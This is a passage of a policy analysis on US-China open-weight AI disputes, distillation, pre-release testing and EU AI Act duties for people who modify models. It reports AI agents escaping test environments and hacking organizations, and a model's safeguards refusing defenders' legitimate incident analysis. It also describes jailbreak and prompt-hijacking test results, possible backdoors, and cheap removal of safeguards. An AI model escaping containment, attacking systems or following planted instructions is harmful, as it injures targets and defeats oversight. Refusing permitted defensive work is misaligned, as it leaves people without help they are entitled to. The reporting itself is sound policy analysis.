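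Officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Commerce lifted the limits on June 30, DW reported. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new GPT-5.6, according to Dawn.

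The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the order unprecedented because it treated remote use of a model as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Such an order works quickly on a closed model but would do much less against published weights, because the developer cannot control copies that others have downloaded and American export rules generally exclude information that is already public.

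The shutdown made open models more attractive. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded an AI music start-up and had come to depend on Fable 5, told Dawn it was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 at about the same time. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June. The order came in mid-June, so it can explain only the end of that decline, and price probably explains more of it.

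### Kimi K3 and the distillation accusations

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16. The model was about one to five months behind the best closed models, depending on the measure, and its release shook investors' confidence in America's lead. Within a week, senior officials accused Moonshot of building it with American technology.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. He also accused the company of illegally acquiring NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies for stealing intellectual property, as Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reported.

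Distillation is an ordinary technique that Stanford used to make Alpaca. The dispute is about using it on a large scale without permission from the developer whose model is distilled. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture.

The timing suggests that Kratsios's account is incomplete. Before Moonshot announced K3, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about two and a half weeks, first for a few days in June and then from July 1. That is long enough to collect answers and train on them at the end of development, since the final training of s1-32B took 26 minutes, but too short to explain most of a 2.8-trillion-weight model's ability. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models over a longer period.

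There is better evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models more generally. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. That is one company's accusation against its competitors, but in November people familiar with Z.AI's and Moonshot's work said that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This suggests that both had been using American models' outputs.

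Those safeguards come from the companies rather than the government. Anthropic limits changes to a conversation's history, looks for accounts that extract answers in bulk, and bans them or cuts their quotas. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) says Anthropic reported that these steps cut the amount of reasoning text others could extract by 90 to 99 percent. The company acknowledged that the steps also cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers.

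### Reports of bans

Officials had several ways to act against Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relayed a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning specific models to banning them all. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes other options that the administration had considered:

- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
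- adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply
- an official advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models

On July 22, more than 200 start-ups wrote to Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to oppose a ban. They warned that a ban could weaken American start-ups and leave the largest AI companies with a monopoly, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express.

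### The open letter

Two days later, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other firms signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories, including Hugging Face and the makers of Ollama, LM Studio and Unsloth, whose software many home users depend on.

The signers make an economic case first. Start-ups, universities and hospitals can build on a published model without training their own or paying frontier prices for routine work. They can keep their data, adapt the model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. Many companies can offer the same open model, so they have to compete on price.

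The signers admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. More people can also examine an open model and find its faults, while a closed one may fail in ways outsiders can't see. The signers ask the government to fund shared datasets and testing tools, give researchers more computing power and avoid "premature restrictions".

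An incident that month supports part of this argument. Between July 9 and 13, two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to a Hugging Face analysis reported in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Staff at Hugging Face, one of the targets, first asked Fable 5 to help analyze the attack, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish their defensive work from hacking. They then used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers, and contained the attack quickly.

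GLM-5.2 was useful because no provider could refuse the request, and an attacker would value it for the same reason. Closed providers could also help defenders by giving vetted security teams access with fewer limits, although Hugging Face needed help immediately. The incident shows that an open model can be valuable in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

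The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes restrictions more broadly. It argues that open and closed models suit different purposes and that the government shouldn't favor one way of developing AI. In its view, restrictions now threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. It also worries that a government could interfere with access to information more easily if everyone depended on a few closed services. The June order partly supports that concern, since every user in the world lost access to two models because of one letter. Cato's article is weaker on the most dangerous abilities, because it treats cybersecurity as a concern about AI in general and does not discuss biological weapons.

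### Anthropic's case for testing

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only one of the three big closed developers that hadn't signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in a statement of the company's position that it has never asked for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good".

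Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its weights, because it could train its most dangerous model in secret. Amodei also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights matter here, but he argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

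He proposes three measures instead: stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei disagrees with the letter's signers about whether wide access favors defenders. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Biology supports his position better than hacking does, because a defender can sometimes fix a security flaw within hours. His argument is weaker on how much a model helps with the physical work, since OpenAI's altered gpt-oss was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

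A pre-release test could answer some of these questions if the testers retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Amodei also accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks Beijing may agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten China too.

Mishcon de Reya (2026), a British law firm, found Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible. It added that restricting access could favor large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced tools.

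### A trade: regular American releases

American AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can work together against theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes granting the exemption to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, with each model released only after it passes an independent risk evaluation.

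The proposal responds to how widely developers use Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5 percent. Developers had published 151,448 modified versions of Qwen models there. According to the institute, American companies release models too irregularly for anyone to plan around their releases.

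The institute cites several tests to show that Chinese models are risky. A US government laboratory found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 percent for American models. That difference matters little for deliberate misuse of open weights, because a user can remove the refusals from an American open model too. Hijacking, which the laboratory also tested, matters more to ordinary users. In a hijacking, someone else plants instructions, for instance on a web page, and an AI agent follows them. Agents running on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so the weakness does not come from publishing the weights.

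The institute also warns that a developer could train hidden behavior into a model, though it notes that there is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model.

The bargain depends on models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe to publish, and the institute admits that this range may be narrow. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, an American company could publish a model of about that age without giving attackers much they didn't already have. But a published model is easier to distill than one behind an API, because its developer can't see or block the requests. Companies that fear distillation would therefore lose their main defense against it on any model they publish.

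Hedlin (2026) also argues, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. Better American models would help people who want a trustworthy model, but they wouldn't stop someone with dangerous aims from choosing whichever model has the fewest safeguards.

### Commercial interests

NVIDIA benefits from open models because they create chip customers beyond a handful of large AI companies. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many start-ups that signed the letter rely on cheap models. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models and face price pressure from Chinese models. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, a Trump adviser,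 warned that safety rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors.

OpenAI has interests on both sides. It signed the letter and has published open models of its own, and a spokesperson said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". But the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. That report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement, unless Anthropic was lobbying for restrictions on distillation and chips, which would also hold back its competitors.

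These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

### The August testing framework

On August 4 the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing advanced models before release, but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers only closed models with the most advanced abilities and national security risks. It has a 30-day review period and a clause saying that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The program is voluntary, so it could not have compelled Moonshot or Alibaba to submit their models even if it had covered open ones.

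As a result, the government had an agreed way to examine closed models, which their providers could later correct or withdraw, but had none for open models, which nobody could recall. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

Mitchell reported the next day that officials had told companies they might extend the framework to open models, and WIRED reported on August 12 that they would do so for frontier models. In late November the White House still described its policy as "strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. A government can support open models while testing them, and this position was far from the bans discussed in July.

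The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reported that five Democratic senators asked Trump to support a law on testing the most advanced American models. They warned that secretive, case-by-case limits on American systems would make Chinese models look more dependable. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI, according to Nolan (2026).

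### Measures since August

In October and November, Congress worked mainly on what the government itself may buy. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department and names ten developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI.

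| Measure | Status | Who would have to comply | Effect on a copy at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| August testing framework | voluntary and unpublished | developers of advanced closed models that take part | none |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | considered in 2025 | American hosting companies | none directly |
| Entity List | considered, not used by mid-October | Americans who supply a listed developer | none directly |
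| China FIREWALL Act | introduced in October | federal agencies and their suppliers | none |
| Section 1651 | in the Senate's defense bill | Defense Department and its suppliers | none |
| Rule on overseas computing | in force since November 19 | operators of certain foreign data centers | none, but new models may come later |
| China's technology export catalogue | draft; registration already required | Chinese developers | none, but new models may come later |

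Section 1651 also covers "derivative models", which it defines to include fine-tuned, distilled, merged and quantized versions. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B would count, and on a plain reading, R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek R1, would too. Inspectors could often identify a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's, because fine-tuning hardly changes most of them. Distillation would be much harder to prove, because the new model has its own weights and may share only patterns in its output with the original.

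*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reviews a report that two House committees published in November on American companies' dependence on Chinese open models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, told the committees they chose such models for their price, performance and flexibility. Anysphere had built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Uren found the report vague about the security risks but praised its proposal to support American open models.

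The software industry continued to oppose restrictions. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

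### Who a ban on Chinese models would reach

None of the American proposals in the table would require a private person to delete a model. Congress could pass a law that did, as Britain has done with tools for making child abuse images, but the police would struggle to find the files. Even the number of users is unknown. In August, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, but the House committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of these models because it excludes copies that people run themselves.

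A hosting ban would matter more for large models than for small ones. Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, so most of its American users would have to find a foreign service or another model. Someone running Qwen3.8-27B on a gaming card would be unaffected until they wanted a new model or a modified version. If the ban also covered websites that distribute weights, Hugging Face would have to remove Chinese models, and American users would lose their most convenient source. They could still use Chinese websites, or torrents as they did with LLaMA, though casual users might not bother.

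The Entity List is an awkward tool for this purpose because it normally controls what Americans send to a listed company, not what they receive from it, such as a downloaded model. Axios nevertheless describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access, and many businesses would probably stop using the models to avoid legal trouble.

A ban on American use would also leave the models available abroad. A criminal in another country could use one to attack an American company that was barred from using it for defense. A rule barring American developers from publishing their weights would have a similar problem as long as Chinese developers kept publishing theirs. It could reduce misuse only where the American model was better than every foreign one.

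### Slowing the supply of new models

AISI argues that the lag of open models gives defenders time to prepare, which suggests aiming to delay stronger open models rather than ban the use of existing ones. A ban leaves attackers with the same models, but a delay can help even if it never stops stronger models from being released.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 19 may do that. It requires certain foreign data centers to get a license before giving Chinese companies remote use of large amounts of advanced computing power. Guidance published on December 1 gives some operators that already provide such services until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot rents much of its computing power overseas. If it lost it all, it would expect major releases to come a year or more apart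 instead of six months, and one person familiar with the company thought Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027.

Longer gaps between open model releases could give defenders more time. Suppose an open model is five months behind the closed frontier at release, and the frontier advances steadily. If the next open model arrives six months later, the lag grows to 11 months before that release and averages 8. If the next one takes a year, the lag reaches 17 months and averages 11. The real gain would be smaller, because other developers would publish models in the meantime.

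Chinese companies are also adapting. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI, whose larger GLM-5.5 is behind schedule, released GLM-5.4 in November. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

China's government may slow open releases too. On October 16 it proposed requiring a license to export the weights and unpublished technology of a model that meets any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is known to have reached the computing threshold, but four have passed 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3. Weights already public would be exempt, which gives developers a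 reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

The proposal does not necessarily mean Beijing wants to end open releases. Officials have proposed automatic licenses for open-source releases, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a law firm founded in Beijing. The public comment period ended on November 15. Until the final rules take effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register with the Commerce Ministry, but which activities they must register remains unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

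Models that fit on a gaming card are well below both numerical thresholds. Training a model with 27 billion weights on as many as 50 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of China's limit. A small model could still need a license if it ranked in the top ten on some measure, and the ministry has not said whose rankings it will use.

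## European duties for people who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies mainly to companies that develop AI, but some of their duties can pass to a person who modifies someone else's model. Whether they do depends mostly on how much computing the modification takes. Someone with one gaming card would normally need more than a decade to reach the threshold, and centuries for some models.

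The Act doesn't specify when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set out a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

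### Two thresholds for developers

The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A model's "provider" is whoever develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name, even if they offer it for free or are based outside Europe.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a description. The smallest LLaMA of 2023, at about 4 × 10²² operations, is below that threshold, and Llama 3 8B, at 7.2 × 10²³, is above it. Exceptions are possible in both directions. For example, a program that only plays chess is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold by mid-2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or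 not*.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most capable models and could cause harm on a large scale. Its provider can try to prove otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some duties, but they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

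| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | yes | no | yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| Policy on complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of the training data | yes | yes | yes |
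| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

The exemption exists because outsiders can already learn a good deal about a model from its open release. The release may not reveal what the model was trained on, so the two duties about training data remain.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free, although it may include proportionate safety restrictions. A license doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use, requires a separate license above a certain number of users, or requires payment above a certain scale. Qwen3.8-27B's Apache 2.0 license should qualify. Muse Spark Open's license probably doesn't, because of its $20 million revenue threshold.

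Whether the largest open models count as posing systemic risk depends partly on how much text their developers trained them on. The usual formula estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If only the weights used for each token are counted, Kimi K3 would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, Muse Spark Open after about 40 trillion, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which uses far fewer weights per token, after more than 100 trillion.

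### The one-third test

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Some modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computing it took to train the original model, so the guidelines provide a fallback limit. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. If the original model's training compute was above the threshold used, the fallback limit is no higher than the limit based on the real figure.

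A modifier who exceeds the limit must document only the change and the new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

### What it would take on one graphics card

Suppose a developer trained a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B on 36 trillion tokens, a figure that appears in two of the Commission's own examples. The training took

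6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

and a third of that is 1.9 × 10²⁴. Assume that an RTX 5090 can do about 210 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and that the software keeps it 40 percent busy. It then does 84 trillion useful operations a second. The table shows how long the card would take to do various amounts of computing, ignoring limits on memory.

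| Modification or limit | Operations | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| s1-32B, trained to reason on 1,000 examples | 10¹⁹ | 33 hours |
| Fine-tuning the 27-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 54 hours |
| Fallback limit, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10²² | 13 years |
| A third of the original training | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 730 years |
| Fallback limit, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,260 years |

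Training only an adapter would cut the 54 hours to about 36. Because the number of weights affects the original training and the fine-tuning equally, a modifier in effect meets the one-third test by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means more than 12 trillion. A home user with 100 million tokens has less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

A company with rented chips could exceed the fallback limit much more easily. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, 3.3 × 10²² operations take about 23,000 chip-hours, which cost about $93,000 at $4 an hour. Using a third of the original model's training computation would cost about $5.4 million. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to learn how much computation the original took.

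An earlier draft of the guidelines set a much lower limit of roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, whatever the size of the original model, according to *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. One RTX 5090 would take a little over a year to do that much computing. Renting the chips would cost around $8,000, which a determined hobbyist could have afforded.

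### Why the Commission counts computing

The European Commission argues that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though it accepts that this number is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. It expects a modification that uses a third of the original training compute to change the model noticeably and to involve a lot of new data, and the new data makes the copyright duties relevant. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models.

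The Commission also wanted to spare small developers. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently meet the test, which is mainly meant for the future.

### Cheap changes that affect safety

The computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification affects safety. The Financial Times and Alice needed less than ten minutes to strip the safeguards from one of Meta's models. Training an adapter to make deepfakes of a particular woman can take 15 minutes on one card. If the card is no faster than an RTX 5090, that is less than 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or less than 1/400,000 of the lowest limit in the table.

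Some improvements don't involve training. Reasoning alone doubles Qwen3.8-27B's score on the Artificial Analysis index. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing thresholds don't include the computing a model uses when it answers.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test, proposed by the researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, that judges a change by its effect on the model's behavior and risks. Under this test, rewriting the instructions or giving the model documents to consult would usually be minor. Substantial changes would include distillation and altering the weights to get around safeguards. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg would count fine-tuning as minor or substantial depending on how much it changes the model.

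A risk-based test would cover someone who removes a model's safeguards in ten minutes, but it would be harder to apply. Hobbyists would have to test their own models for new dangers, and people have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen alone. A narrower rule could cover only the deliberate removal of safeguards, which uploaders often advertise in a model's name.

Such a rule might still achieve little for ordinary models. Modifiers would have to document the change, publish a summary of the new data and have a copyright policy, none of which makes the model safer. The rule would matter more for models with systemic risk, because anyone who published an uncensored version would have to test it and reduce its risks. Most hobbyists couldn't do that, so the rule would in effect forbid them to publish one.

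The Commission could arguably apply the current rule this way already, though no court has settled the question. The threshold of a third of the original computing is only an indicator of whether a change was significant, and removing a powerful model's refusals could significantly change its systemic risk. The FAQ supports the opposite reading, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original computing.

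### Who is responsible below the limit

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines makes clear who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier does not become its provider. By implication, the original developer is responsible, though it may know nothing about the change. Orrick suggests that developers could require customers to report modifications, but open-source licenses leave little room for such a requirement because they must let people change the model freely.

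The guidelines also don't explain whether a modifier should add up a series of small changes. Orrick recommends keeping a running total. It also suggests that someone who publishes a modified model under their own name or trademark may become responsible for it, even after a small change. That could apply to many of the altered models on Hugging Face, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that only significant changes count.

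The original developer of a model with systemic risk should probably plan for cheap modifications. The Commission shifts the duties to whoever makes a very large change because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on risk. That reasoning doesn't excuse a developer who ignores the removal of refusals, which anyone can foresee. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is one way to assess that risk before release. The Act doesn't require anyone to run such a test on a model below the systemic-risk threshold.

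### Other rules for home modifiers

Someone who modifies a model and keeps it at home has not placed it on the market, so the provider's duties do not apply. The Act also exempts purely personal, non-professional use from the duties of "deployers", its term for those who use an AI system. It is less clear whether someone who uploads a modified model for others has a provider's duties. The guidelines list uploading to a public repository as a way of placing a model on the market, but the Act's definition also requires "a commercial activity", which can include giving something away. A hobbyist with no business interest may fall outside that definition.

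A person who uses the same model for work is a deployer and may have to label deepfakes. Some uses bring much heavier duties, even if the modification took little computing. For example, the Act classes screening job applicants as high-risk, and someone who adapts a model for it may become the provider of a high-risk system, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. Retraining a system that is already high-risk has the same effect only if it counts as a substantial modification, and *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that changes planned in the system's original assessment don't count. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such uses to December 2, 2027.

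The Act also bans certain practices outright. Under a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026, companies may not sell or give away an AI system intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent this. Deployers may not use a system to make such material.

It is unclear whether the ban covers an adapter file that someone shares online. The European Commission's help site for the Act explains that a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A finished "nudify" app is clearly a system, but an adapter alone may not be. Someone who makes the images privately may also fall under the exemption for personal use. Criminal laws on deepfakes and abuse images can apply in both cases. Laws against fraud, threats and hacking apply whatever tool a person uses,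 and data-protection and copyright law may restrict what a modifier can train on and publish.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

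The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Open-source developers must also publish these summaries.

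The most prominent inquiry concerns closed models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act, which has exemptions for research, covers these incidents.

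None of the publicly reported actions is against someone who modified another developer's model. The AI Office prefers to talk to companies before using its formal powers, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Campaigners have urged the office to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

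The July 2025 guidelines appear unchanged as of early December 2026. The Commission has promised to review them as technology and the market develop. It could lower or replace the one-third limit without amending the Act.
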